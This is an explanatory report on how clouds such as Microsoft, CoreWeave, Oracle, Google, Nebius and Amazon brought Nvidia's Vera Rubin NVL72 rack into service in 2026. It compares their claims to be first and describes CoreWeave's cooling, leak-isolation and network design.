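# The first cloud deployments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, June to December 2026

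## What is a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and what must happen before a cloud can rent it out?

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a cabinet-sized computer for training and running large AI models. Nvidia, the American chip company that designed it, named it after the astronomer Vera Rubin. Its 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) share links so fast that software can treat them as a single machine. The rack is usually compared with two earlier Nvidia racks that have the same number of GPUs, the GB200 NVL72 and the GB300 NVL72. Both are called Grace Blackwell, after their chips.

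Many AI developers rent such machines from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), or from specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out GPUs. A reputation for having new hardware early is worth money to all of these companies, and most public information about the rollout comes from them or from Nvidia. Their announcements are hard to compare because one company claims a "first" for a successful diagnostic test and another for a rack that a customer has begun to use.

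### Inside the rack

The rack is built from what Nvidia calls superchips, each of which joins two Rubin GPUs to one Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor that prepares data and hands out work. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an article Kyle Aubrey wrote for Nvidia's technical marketing, shows two superchips on each tray that slides into the rack, so a full rack of 18 trays has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

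Nvidia's specification table rates each GPU at 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations a second) for running a finished model in NVFP4, a four-bit number format, and at 35 petaflops for training. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the one for running models is "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, while the training one is "dense" and does not assume this. For the whole rack, the figures are 3,600 petaflops for running models and 2,520 for training.

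Each GPU also has 288 GB of HBM4, a fast memory stacked beside the processor, for a total of 20.7 TB per rack. This memory has to hold the model and the working data for every conversation in progress. The CPUs add up to 54 TB of slower LPDDR5X memory. A 1.8 TB/s link connects each CPU to its GPUs, and Aubrey explains that programs can address both kinds of memory as one pool, so they can keep data a GPU doesn't currently need in the CPU's memory.

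The words "up to" matter because two racks with the same name may have different amounts of CPU memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* cited an industry analysis, which Nvidia had not confirmed, that the company might fit less CPU memory because of high prices. It added that the amount could vary by customer and that clouds might order more than the standard.

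NVLink 6, the sixth generation of Nvidia's link between GPUs, connects every GPU in the rack to every other through dedicated switch chips. Nvidia's table lists a total bandwidth of 216 TB/s, or 3 TB/s per GPU. Older documents list 260 TB/s, or about 3.6 TB/s per GPU, which is the per-GPU figure Nvidia (2026) announced in January.

The difference dates from late October 2026, when Nvidia revised its published specifications. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the company told the hardware site Wccftech that the earlier numbers had been preliminary design targets and that the new ones were what the system sustains in volume production. The old and new values appear together in a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026):

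| Bandwidth | Preliminary | Final |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink, whole rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| GPU memory, per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| GPU memory, whole rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Network outside the rack, per GPU | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| Network outside the rack, whole rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |

The memory is slower because Nvidia now runs each connection pin at 9.375 gigabits a second, down from about 10.75. The ratings of 50 and 35 petaflops did not change, but the bandwidth cuts narrow Rubin's advantage over Blackwell. Aubrey had put a Rubin GPU at twice Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth and 2.8 times its memory bandwidth, and the final ratios are roughly 1.7 and 2.4. Anything companies published before late October, including Nvidia's own July posts, uses the older numbers.

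### One rack, one computer

Until the Blackwell generation, a GPU's fastest links reached only the other GPUs in its own server. Aubrey describes the first NVL72 as the design that extended those links to every GPU in the rack. This matters because a Rubin GPU can exchange data nearly seven times as fast within the rack (3 TB/s) as outside it (0.45 TB/s).

Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which depends heavily on those links. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", spread across many GPUs, and it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts. Tokens must repeatedly travel to the right GPUs and the results must return, so the processors sit idle whenever the links cannot keep up.

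CoreWeave says its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, places work within a single group of NVLink-connected GPUs whenever possible. Nvidia also extends encryption across the rack, and says the NVL72 is the first rack-scale system to protect data on the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections together. This is useful to a company that wants to run a valuable model on someone else's hardware.

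Jobs too large for one rack run on several, joined into a cluster by a scale-out network. Each rack connects to this network through cards that Nvidia calls ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. Another processor, BlueField-4, handles networking and security tasks so that the main chips do not have to. A cloud can build the scale-out network with either InfiniBand or Ethernet. CoreWeave offers both. It calls InfiniBand the default for most deployments and says its Ethernet design can connect more than 120,000 GPUs.

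CoreWeave's figure for these cards, 1.6 terabits a second per GPU, matches Nvidia's 0.4 terabytes a second. At eight bits to a byte, 1.6 terabits is 0.2 terabytes, and Nvidia counts traffic in both directions, which doubles it to 0.4.

The rack is liquid-cooled, and its trays contain no fans, hoses or cables. Nvidia says this design cuts the assembly of a compute tray from hours to one minute. The coolant can enter the rack at 45°C, which is warm enough for a data centre to use dry coolers instead of chillers. The rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), which covered photographs of racks arriving at a data centre that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted in August. The rack is also fragile, so it needs careful transport, and the site must be able to bear its weight.

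Nvidia's table has no power figure for a single rack, but it lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs as the capacity of a 100-megawatt "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre used only for AI. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for a rack's 72 GPUs. If the 100 megawatts cover the whole site, the rack itself draws somewhat less, because cooling and networking use part of that power.

An announcement that mentions "Vera Rubin" may refer to a product other than this rack. Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs on a smaller board of eight, the HGX Rubin NVL8, and racks that contain only Vera CPUs. For example, a benchmark by the cloud company DeepInfra that Nvidia publicised in July tested the CPU, not the NVL72. Another product, the Groq 3 LPX rack, works alongside the NVL72 to run models faster, and Nvidia assumes that pairing when it projects up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt.

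### From factory to customer

The start of production is hard to date because Nvidia has used the term loosely. In January 2026, it said Rubin was in "full production". ServeTheHome (2026), a site that covers server hardware, reported from the same launch that Nvidia had working chips but was not yet shipping the hardware, and that the production ramp would not begin until the second half of the year. Nvidia later said at GTC Taipei that production shipments would start in the fall. In July, it described the rack as "ramping into full production". At the end of October, TecStudio reported Nvidia's confirmation that the rack was in full production and had begun shipping to customers the week before. The racks that clouds were testing in June and July therefore came before the production shipments.

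Between the factory and an ordinary customer lie six stages. Companies do not use the terms uniformly, but the events behind them are distinct.

| Stage | What happens | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A rack arrives at the cloud's data centre | The cloud has the hardware | Whether it works, and whether the site can power and cool it |
| Bring-up | Engineers install the rack, switch it on and get its hardware and software to run | The machine starts | Whether it reaches its rated speed and stays stable |
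| Validation | Engineers test the rack against its specification | This rack works as designed under test | How it copes with customers' work, or as part of a large cluster |
| Early access | Chosen customers run their own software | Outsiders can use the system | Price, capacity, and when anyone else gets in |
| Preview | The cloud publishes a limited offer, usually by application | The service exists as a defined product | Full service guarantees, and which applicants succeed |
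| General availability | The cloud declares the service open to all its customers | The cloud is ready to support it as a regular product | How much capacity there is, and where |

Nadella's photographs and Nvidia's July report that Nebius had received its first rack in Finland show only that racks had been delivered. CoreWeave claimed more in June 2026, when it announced that it was the first cloud provider to bring up and validate the rack. It said it had managed to "validate and successfully run diagnostics". Running diagnostics on a machine with 1,296 Nvidia and memory chips, by Nvidia's count, is difficult, but it did not mean that a customer could log in. CoreWeave ended the announcement by inviting interested companies to request a briefing on capacity planning and the timeline for getting started.

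"Early access" has two meanings in Nvidia's July posts. Nvidia supplied Nebius with a rack ahead of others so that Nebius could check the whole system before any customer used it. Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that builds AI systems through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), had early access as a customer, using a rack in Google's cloud through Google Cloud and Nvidia. Only the second case shows that an outside team could use the machine, and even there the startup's cofounder Lasse Espeholt spoke of testing infrastructure, which falls short of training a finished model.

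The word "running" is even looser. Nvidia has written that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. A rack is running from bring-up onward, so the statement could describe either a laboratory test or a commercial service.

### Instances and reserved clusters

A cloud can sell the same rack in two ways, and the stages apply differently to each.

The more visible way of selling is by the instance, a named unit of computing in the provider's catalogue. Customers pay for the time they use, or commit to a longer period for a lower price. Google's instance for this rack, the A5X, is "bare-metal", which means that customers get the machine directly, without the software layer that clouds normally use to divide one computer among several tenants. Google says that customers can combine A5X instances into clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs at one site. The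 terms "preview" and "general availability" apply to this way of selling because they describe what is in the catalogue.

The other way is to reserve whole clusters. An AI developer signs a contract, often for several years, for a set amount of computing power, and the cloud installs racks to supply it. The two sides may agree before the hardware exists. In July, for instance, Nvidia described a multibillion-dollar agreement between Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral to expand AI infrastructure in Europe, with Mistral using thousands of Rubin GPUs. Every thousand GPUs fill about 14 racks, far more than a startup needs to try out an instance. Nvidia wrote about those GPUs in the future tense, as the racks were still to come.

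A customer with a reserved cluster can start work once the cloud hands it over, and neither side has to publish that date. A large AI lab could therefore be training on hundreds of racks before the cloud's public catalogue lists a Vera Rubin instance. A cloud may also declare general availability when long-term contracts have already taken most of its racks, so a new customer may find the instance listed but none free to rent. The date of general availability shows roughly when ordinary customers could apply, but the first serious work may have begun earlier.

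### The promises of January 2026

Nvidia launched the Rubin platform at CES on January 5, 2026, and promised that its partners would offer Rubin-based products in the second half of the year. It also named eight companies, without ranking them, that would be among the first to deploy Vera Rubin instances in 2026. They were four hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure) and four specialist AI clouds (CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale).

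Nvidia said Microsoft's future "Fairwater" data centres would scale to hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin superchips. At 36 superchips per rack, even 100,000 would fill almost 2,800 racks. Nvidia also listed AI labs, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, that were "looking to" the platform to train and serve their models, but it did not say which cloud would serve which lab, or when.

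A cloud could meet its commitment to "deploy" instances in 2026 by having only some racks running by December. Nvidia did not mention previews, general availability or quantities. It added in its legal notice that many of the products were still in development and that it would offer them "on a when-and-if-available basis". CoreWeave was the only one of the eight clouds with a more precise date, the second half of 2026.

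## Which clouds received the first racks, and which was first?

Microsoft was the first of the clouds covered here to announce a working Vera Rubin NVL72, on March 13, 2026, but that rack was in a laboratory. CoreWeave announced on June 1 that it had finished validating one. News of racks at Oracle, Google and Nebius followed between mid-June and late July. Amazon's first firm date is December 1, when its service opened. Almost all of these dates are for announcements, and the racks arrived earlier, in some cases by an unknown number of weeks.

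### Samples and a laboratory rack

In late February, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers that week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Samples are early units that let buyers test a product and prepare for it before regular deliveries begin. In the quoted remarks, Kress did not name the customers or say whether they had received whole racks. Tom's Hardware expected them to test the platform first and deploy it in the second half of 2026 or early 2027.

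Within about three weeks, one of those customers had switched on a full rack. On March 13, Microsoft (2026) called itself the "first cloud to bring up an NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 system for validation". Satya Nadella, its chief executive, posted the same claim on X, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft Brings Up First NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 System* (2026). "For validation" means the testing was still to come.

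Three days later, in a blog post for Nvidia's GTC conference, Microsoft (2026) made the narrower claim that it was the first "hyperscale cloud" to power on the rack, a term that excludes specialists such as CoreWeave. The company said the machine was "in our labs", and Microsoft planned to bring the racks into its Azure data centres over the following months.

Customers cannot use a laboratory rack, but it gives the cloud provider time to prepare. Converge Digest, which covers the networking industry, wrote that hyperscalers increasingly test new GPU systems months before commercial use so they can redesign their networks, power supply and optical links around them. Microsoft had a lot to prepare because, by its own count, it had installed hundreds of thousands of Grace Blackwell GPUs in less than a year.

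### Deliveries from May to August

Nvidia designs the NVL72, but other companies build it. The system builders that Nvidia (2026) listed on May 31 included the American companies Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Each new generation therefore has separate "firsts" for the builders and the clouds.

Dell and CoreWeave announced their first racks together. On May 31, Converge Digest's *Dell Ships Liquid-Cooled Racks with Vera Rubin NVL72 to CoreWeave* (2026) reported that Dell had confirmed shipping the racks to CoreWeave and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had mentioned the shipments at the Computex trade fair in Taipei. CoreWeave confirmed that it had a "fully working" rack online. The next day, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had brought up the rack and completed "rigorous system-level validation".

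CoreWeave must have received the rack before May 31, the day the delivery became public, because a rack that left Dell that day could hardly have been installed, started up and tested by June 1. The actual delivery date is unknown. In July, Nvidia wrote of "months of co-engineering work" before CoreWeave's announcement, but some of that work may have been done before the rack arrived.

The claim to be first was well timed for Nvidia, which was promoting Vera Rubin at its own conference in Taipei. Jain (2026), in *Michael Dell Says 'We're Thrilled'*, reported that CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% before the market opened on June 1. Nvidia's news was also circulating that morning, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the claim.

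Oracle was next. On June 17, Mujtaba reported in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Wccftech) that Oracle and CoreWeave had received racks for validation. The evidence for Oracle was a set of pictures shared by Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud. Mujtaba described the two companies as "among the first" to bring up the system, but did not say that Oracle claimed to be first.

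The same article calls CoreWeave's machine "the second system", which more likely refers to the order of the pictures than the order of arrival, since Mujtaba credits Thiagarajan with sharing them first. CoreWeave had announced a validated rack 16 days before the article, while Oracle's was still in testing. CoreWeave's video shows its rack coming off a truck.

Nvidia published a broader list on July 21. The next day, Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, described it as a list of clouds where racks were running: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show who received racks first. Mitchell called the rollout the platform's "commercial arrival", which overstates it because the racks were described only as "running".

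Nvidia reported that the startup Ineffable Intelligence was already using a rack in Google's cloud, so Google must have received the hardware and got it running some time before July 21. Nvidia gave no delivery date. The first public reports on Google's rivals described earlier stages of deployment.

Nebius is missing from Mitchell's version of the list but appears in the version now on Nvidia's page, at the end and out of alphabetical order. Nvidia evidently added the name when it published a separate item about the company. Nvidia wrote there that Nebius had "recently received" its first rack at its site in Finland. The item is dated "Tuesday, July 24", but July 24, 2026 was a Friday.

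The item more likely appeared on Friday, July 24, because Mitchell's article of July 22 covers the other announcements that Nvidia made on Tuesday, July 21, but doesn't mention Nebius. On either date, the rack had already reached Finland. It arrived in time for Nebius's own plans. Nebius (2026) had promised in January to offer Vera Rubin to customers from the second half of the year.

In its item about Nebius, Nvidia wrote that the rack had arrived and that Nebius would check the whole system before customers used it. In its list, however, Nvidia included Nebius among the clouds whose racks were already running. Nvidia repeated all five names on August 26, when it published its quarterly results (Nvidia, 2026). If the list is accurate, Nebius had switched on its rack by then.

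ServerNews published Nadella's photographs of racks arriving at a Microsoft data centre on August 24. They fit the rollout that Microsoft had promised in the spring, but they were not the company's first racks. It had one in a laboratory in March, and Nvidia listed Azure racks as running in July. The photographs may show the first racks to reach one of Microsoft's commercial data centres, but Nvidia did not specify whether the Azure racks running in July were still in a laboratory.

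Nvidia's production shipments may have begun by then. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on August 26, Kress said they had started "earlier this month", but TecStudio reported that they started in late October. The two may have meant different products, because Kress referred to "Vera Rubin" in general and TecStudio to the rack. If Kress meant complete racks, the ones in Nadella's photographs could have come from regular production. Otherwise they were probably early units, like the racks of June and July.

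### When did Amazon receive its racks?

By late August, Nvidia had reported that racks were running at five of the eight clouds it had named in January. It had not reported any at Lambda or Nscale, two of the specialist AI clouds, or at Amazon, the only hyperscaler left out.

Amazon's absence from Nvidia's list does not prove that it had no racks. In its August results, Nvidia wrote of "partners including" the five, so it did not present the list as complete. Amazon may also have been testing racks without announcing it.

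Kress gave investors three pieces of information on August 26 that bear on Amazon, but none of them dates a rack:

- Nvidia had received Vera Rubin purchase orders from every major hyperscaler. That presumably includes Amazon, but an order can precede a delivery by months.
- Amazon was to deploy two million additional Nvidia GPUs, beginning in the quarter that ran from late July to late October. Kress did not say that the first of them would be Rubin GPUs.
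- Shipments of Vera CPUs to Amazon were to start in the same quarter. Kress said this while discussing the CPU as a product in its own right, so it is not evidence that Amazon was about to receive an NVL72.

Nvidia has also described the timing of the two million GPUs differently. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, dates their deployment to 2027 and 2028. On that schedule, the agreement is not relevant to the racks Amazon used in 2026.

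According to the same post by Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with the largest clouds, Amazon declared its Vera Rubin services, including NVL72 systems, generally available on December 1. This is the first firm date, and Amazon must have installed and tested racks before then. If Amazon really had none running on August 26, its first racks started running in the 14 weeks between the two dates, though they could have been delivered earlier.

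### The announcements in order

The dates below are when each event was announced or reported, and "by" means the event probably happened earlier. The stages are the six described in the previous section.

| Date in 2026 | Cloud | Event | Stage reached | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 13 | Microsoft | Switches on a rack, which it later places in its laboratories | Bring-up | Microsoft |
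| By May 31 | CoreWeave | Receives a rack built by Dell | Delivery | Dell and CoreWeave, reported by Converge Digest |
| June 1 | CoreWeave | Announces that the rack has passed system-level tests | Validation | CoreWeave |
| By June 17 | Oracle | Shows pictures of a rack that it is testing | Bring-up, with validation under way | An Oracle executive, reported by Mujtaba |
| By July 21 | Google | Has a startup working on a rack | Early access | Nvidia |
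| By July 21 | Microsoft, Oracle | Have racks "running" | At least bring-up | Nvidia, reported by Mitchell |
| By about July 24 | Nebius | Receives its first rack, in Finland | Delivery | Nvidia |
| By August 24 | Microsoft | Unpacks racks at a data centre | Delivery | Nadella, reported by ServerNews |
| By August 26 | Nebius | Has a rack "running" | At least bring-up | Nvidia |
| December 1 | Amazon | Opens its service | General availability | Buck |

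### Do the claims to be first conflict?

Dell made the broadest claim. In a post that Jain quoted, it announced that "the world's first" Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had arrived. This cannot be literally true if Microsoft switched one on in March. In the next sentence, Dell described the machine as the first working PowerEdge XE9812, which is its own version of the rack. That narrower claim is plausible and does not conflict with anything Microsoft wrote.

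CoreWeave claims an "industry-first" bring-up and validation in the headline of its announcement, but in the text it claims only to be the first "AI cloud provider" to bring up the system. If "AI cloud" means a company that specialises in AI computing, the narrower claim excludes Microsoft and both companies can be right. The headline claim contradicts Microsoft's statement of 11 weeks earlier.

CoreWeave's claim to be first can be true only if it powered on its own rack before March 13. This is possible, since its announcement doesn't say when it did so, but it would be odd for a company so keen to be first to leave Microsoft's claim unchallenged for 11 weeks.

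Reports also tend to drop the qualifier "AI". Jain's article called CoreWeave the "first AI cloud provider" in the text but the "First Cloud Provider" in a subheading. Converge Digest made a weaker claim, summarising CoreWeave's position on May 31 as being "among the first" to have a fully operational rack.

CoreWeave has the stronger claim to have validated a rack first. It announced on June 1 that it had validated the whole rack, while Microsoft's March statements show that it had begun validation but include no results. Microsoft had a long head start, so it could have finished before June 1 without announcing it. There is also no common test that a rack must pass to count as validated, and CoreWeave did not list its tests in the announcement, so outsiders cannot compare its work with Microsoft's.

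The two racks were also in different settings. Microsoft's was in a laboratory, while CoreWeave described its rack as part of its cloud platform, with its own cooling and management equipment attached, which is closer to what customers will eventually use. Chen Goldberg, who leads product and engineering at CoreWeave, said the company's work would let Vera Rubin perform "not just in a lab, but at production scale". The rack was still far from that scale, and the customer that CoreWeave quoted, the trading firm Jane Street, spoke only of its plans for the system.

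Nvidia is best placed to settle which company was first because it supplied the technology to both. In CoreWeave's June announcement, Buck praised the company's record with new hardware but did not call it the first. In its July post, Nvidia called CoreWeave "the first AI cloud to bring up and validate" the rack. That wording supports CoreWeave without contradicting Microsoft, and Nvidia has good reason to avoid offending either company, since both are large customers.

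Microsoft was probably the first cloud to switch on a rack, and CoreWeave was probably the first specialist AI cloud to do so. CoreWeave was probably also the first cloud of any kind to announce a completed validation. This ranking covers only companies that publicised their progress. Nvidia sent its February samples to more than one customer, and any of them could have started a rack without announcing it. Google, for example, made considerable progress in private. By the time Nvidia reported on Google's racks in July, an outside team was already working on one, a stage that neither Microsoft nor CoreWeave had claimed to have reached when it announced that it was first.

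## How did CoreWeave turn its first rack into a service?

When CoreWeave announced on June 1, 2026 that it had validated a Vera Rubin NVL72, it had one working rack and no customers using it. The first customer for the system, the AI software company Cognition, brought up a cluster in early September. CoreWeave then announced "limited availability" at the time of its autumn conference, held from September 29 to October 1. CoreWeave's deployment is the best documented in the rollout, although most of the documents are the company's own.

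### What the June tests covered

Server makers number their levels of testing. *Liquid Cooling Solutions*, a datasheet from the American server maker Supermicro, lists L10 for a single system, L11 for a whole rack and L12 for a cluster. CoreWeave said its June tests covered the entire rack, which corresponds to L11. Its announcement doesn't use that label, and its term "system-level validation" sounds like L10. In July, CoreWeave added that it had verified the power, cooling, networking and compute.

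A rack needs its own tests because parts that work separately can fail when combined. The trays share power, coolant and NVLink switches, so a poor connection or weak coolant flow may only show up after assembly. Diagnostics are programs that run each component and check whether it performs as it should. CoreWeave also uses burn-in testing, according to theCUBE Research's *CoreWeave’s Vera Rubin Bet Shows AI Infrastructure Is Becoming a Full-Stack Game*, an analysis based on interviews with the company's executives. Burn-in keeps new hardware under heavy load so that weak parts fail before a customer depends on them. theCUBE Research is not fully independent of CoreWeave, since its parent company, SiliconANGLE Media, ran the rack's online launch event with CoreWeave on June 30.

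CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*, published in July, describes a much harder test than the one the company passed in June. Computing, networking, storage, scheduling and recovery must work together for two weeks without stalling. Testing a single rack cannot show this, because one rack barely uses the scale-out network.

The same post describes an earlier, larger test, in which CoreWeave put a cluster of 576 Blackwell GPUs (eight GB200 racks) through Exemplar Cloud, an Nvidia programme that measures performance on real workloads. The cluster met Nvidia's targets for large-scale training. For Vera Rubin, the post cites only a benchmark with the DeepSeek-R1 model. CoreWeave therefore overstated the June milestone when it said in July that the milestone showed the platform "running at production scale".

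### Valvey, Racky and the lifecycle controller

CoreWeave put so much work into cooling because the rack draws a lot of power, and almost all of it turns into heat that the coolant has to carry away. Peter Salanki, a CoreWeave executive, told theCUBE Research that a Vera Rubin rack can reach 250 kilowatts, compared with about 16 for the racks that were common several years ago. Nvidia's count of GPUs per 100 megawatts implies 180 kilowatts per rack, but Salanki was probably describing the peak that a site must be ready for, while Nvidia's number is an average over a large site.

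CoreWeave built two new pieces of equipment for the rack and connected them to software it already had. The first, Valvey, is a programmable valve assembly. Each rack has one, and it measures the coolant's flow, temperature and pressure and checks for leaks. CoreWeave sends every cooling command for the rack through it, from routine adjustments to an emergency shutdown.

Racky is a control unit at the top of the rack. It collects readings from the power, cooling and environmental sensors, and can control the valves and the power. Racky also takes in data from the GPUs and the building's management system, according to TheCUBE Research. CoreWeave's other software can then work with every rack through the same interface instead of treating each one as a custom installation.

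The Rack LifeCycle Controller is software that coordinates work on a rack from installation onward. According to CoreWeave's *Liquid-Cooled Switching Doubles AI Network Bandwidth Per Rack*, it manages firmware (the built-in software of each device), configuration, health checks and recovery across all the rack's components. For example, it can update a rack's firmware as one operation rather than dozens of separate updates.

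Valvey and Racky were new, but CoreWeave had already used the controller for the GB300, and it had older tools for individual servers. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of AI clouds, explains why CoreWeave needed these tools. Many clouds run customers' work in virtual machines, which software can quickly start on another server. CoreWeave gives customers the physical machine, so replacing a broken one takes more work. To speed this up, the company built controllers for single servers and for its whole fleet. The trays in an NVL72 depend on one another, so it makes sense for the rack to have a controller too.

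All of this is part of Mission Control, CoreWeave's software for running its data centres. CoreWeave says Mission Control detects faulty servers and starts replacing them automatically. It also looks for "stragglers", GPUs that work but run slower than the rest. A straggler can hold up a training job because the other GPUs must wait for its results. One screen displays each rack as a live diagram, and another shows how many GPUs are healthy and how many racks are free for new jobs.

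Little of the cooling equipment is new. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), a data-centre operator's guide, describes flow sensors and control valves as ordinary parts of a liquid-cooled site. But CoreWeave combines them in each rack and lets software operate them. This could be especially useful where another company runs the building. Equinix suggests that the operator's responsibility could end at the coupling where its hose meets the customer's equipment, and Valvey gives CoreWeave a shutoff on its own side of that coupling.

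### When one rack leaks

Several racks can share a coolant distribution unit, which pumps coolant to them and takes the warm liquid back. In each rack, a set of pipes called a manifold divides the coolant among the trays. Sharing a unit saves equipment, but a leak in one rack can affect its neighbours. If engineers had to stop the whole loop to repair the leak, every rack on it would have to shut down.

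CoreWeave says Valvey can isolate a rack automatically without disturbing the others. Its posts describe what each component can do rather than a fixed procedure, but a leak would probably unfold roughly like this:

1. A leak sensor detects liquid, or a change in flow or pressure suggests that coolant is escaping.
2. Racky passes the reading to the control software, which orders a shutdown.
3. Valvey closes the rack's connection to the shared loop. Racky turns off the power, since the chips would soon overheat without coolant.
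4. The other racks keep running on the same loop.
5. The scheduler stops sending jobs to the rack. Any job that was using it restarts on other hardware from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.
6. Engineers drain the rack and repair it. The lifecycle controller checks its firmware, settings and health before it takes new jobs.

Planned maintenance is easier because CoreWeave can move the jobs off the rack before it closes the valves. In both cases, the customer loses the use of up to 72 GPUs until the rack is back in service or CoreWeave supplies another.

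Valvey cannot help if the shared distribution unit fails, because then every rack on the loop loses its coolant. A false alarm could also stop a healthy rack. The Open Compute Project's *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention*, a white paper from an industry group that shares data-centre designs, treats "nuisance alarms" as a problem in their own right. With a manual shutoff valve, which the paper also covers, a technician can look for a puddle before closing it, whereas an automatic system relies on its sensors.

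CoreWeave's product page for Vera Rubin says the cooling system can isolate a fault without taking down "the entire rack". This goes further than the company's engineering posts, which describe a valve assembly that separates one rack from its neighbours. The posts give no figures on how often racks leak, how quickly the valves close or how long a rack stays out of service.

Those figures would matter a great deal because of how CoreWeave runs its data centres. Salanki told theCUBE Research that traditional hyperscalers protect customers by keeping duplicate computing capacity in reserve, while CoreWeave prefers to put as many GPUs as possible to work, accept that some will fail, and recover quickly. That approach suits AI training, where a job can resume from a checkpoint, but it only saves money if recovery is fast. Salanki is also describing competitors, and at least one of them, Microsoft,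 spent months preparing its own data centres for this rack.

### Joining racks into a cluster

Inside the rack, the GPUs communicate over copper, which is fast and uses little power but works only over short distances. To connect racks, customers choose either InfiniBand, a technology built for supercomputers, or Ethernet, the standard network of offices and data centres, with an addition called RoCE.

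Both networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its main processor. This saves time when thousands of GPUs constantly exchange results. CoreWeave says both networks give customers' software the same RDMA interface, so customers shouldn't have to rewrite programs to switch between them. It recommends Ethernet mainly to customers who need very large clusters.

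Ordinary Ethernet can slow down badly when many machines send data at once. CoreWeave uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X equipment, which is designed to prevent this by choosing routes according to current traffic and slowing senders before a link becomes congested. CoreWeave's *Liquid-Cooled Switching* post describes fully liquid-cooled switches that each handle 102.4 terabits a second. CoreWeave extended Valvey and Racky to the switch racks, so the same software manages cooling for both the GPUs and the network.

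CoreWeave reports that the new switches double the bandwidth per rack, and it credits liquid cooling in the report's title. However, it compares them with an older, air-cooled model that also has an older chip, so the figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the cooling and how much from the chip. CoreWeave does argue that liquid cooling makes such dense switches practical.

CoreWeave calls the network "non-blocking", meaning every GPU can use its full 1.6 terabits a second at the same time, whichever GPUs it is communicating with. "Leaf" switches connect to the GPUs, and a second layer of "spine" switches connects the leaf switches to one another.

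A leaf switch with 64 links of equal speed can carry all the traffic from its GPUs if 32 links lead to GPUs and 32 lead to the spine. If a cloud provider saves money by connecting 48 GPUs and leaving 16 links to the spine, the switch is oversubscribed by three to one. Each GPU then gets a third of its bandwidth when all 48 send data to other parts of the cluster at once. The first design, called non-blocking, costs more because it needs more switches and cables, and traffic can still back up if many GPUs send to the same destination.

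CoreWeave has published two figures for how large the Ethernet network can grow. Its press release of June 1 says the Spectrum-X architecture scales to "hundreds of thousands of GPUs in two network tiers". The engineering post later that month says CoreWeave's design supports more than 120,000 GPUs. The press release may describe what Nvidia's technology allows in general rather than CoreWeave's own design.

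Arithmetic favours the smaller figure for the switches that CoreWeave named. Its design is "multi-plane", which means that it divides each GPU's connection among several parallel networks, or planes. Slower links let each switch serve more of them, so a larger number of planes makes a bigger cluster possible. If a switch has *k* links, half of a leaf's links can go to GPUs and each spine can reach *k* leaves, which gives a limit of *k* × *k*/2 GPUs:

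| Planes | Speed of a GPU's link to each plane | Links per switch | Maximum GPUs in two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 Tb/s | 64 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 800 Gb/s | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 400 Gb/s | 256 | 32,768 |
| 8 | 200 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 |

The last row fits "over 120K" well. CoreWeave's posts do not give the number of planes, so the match may be a coincidence. However, eight is the most these switches allow if their 200-gigabit lanes cannot be split further. To connect several hundred thousand GPUs, CoreWeave would need larger switches, a third tier, or less than full bandwidth for each GPU.

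Both numbers are design limits, far above what CoreWeave was running in 2026. A cluster of 120,000 GPUs would fill about 1,670 racks and need roughly 300 megawatts by Nvidia's planning figure. TheCUBE Research put CoreWeave's total power supply at just over one gigawatt, spread across more than 45 data centres. That averages about 22 megawatts per site, enough for about 9,000 Rubin GPUs if a site held nothing else.

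### From one rack to a customer's cluster

In the same interview, CoreWeave said it could go from switching on the power to handing GPUs to customers in "nearly single-digit days". The first Vera Rubin cluster, for Cognition, took much longer. It started in early September, about three months after the validated rack was announced. The shorter time probably applies to hardware that CoreWeave already knows well and has in stock. It can't be used to work out how much of the three months went into engineering and how much into waiting for more racks.

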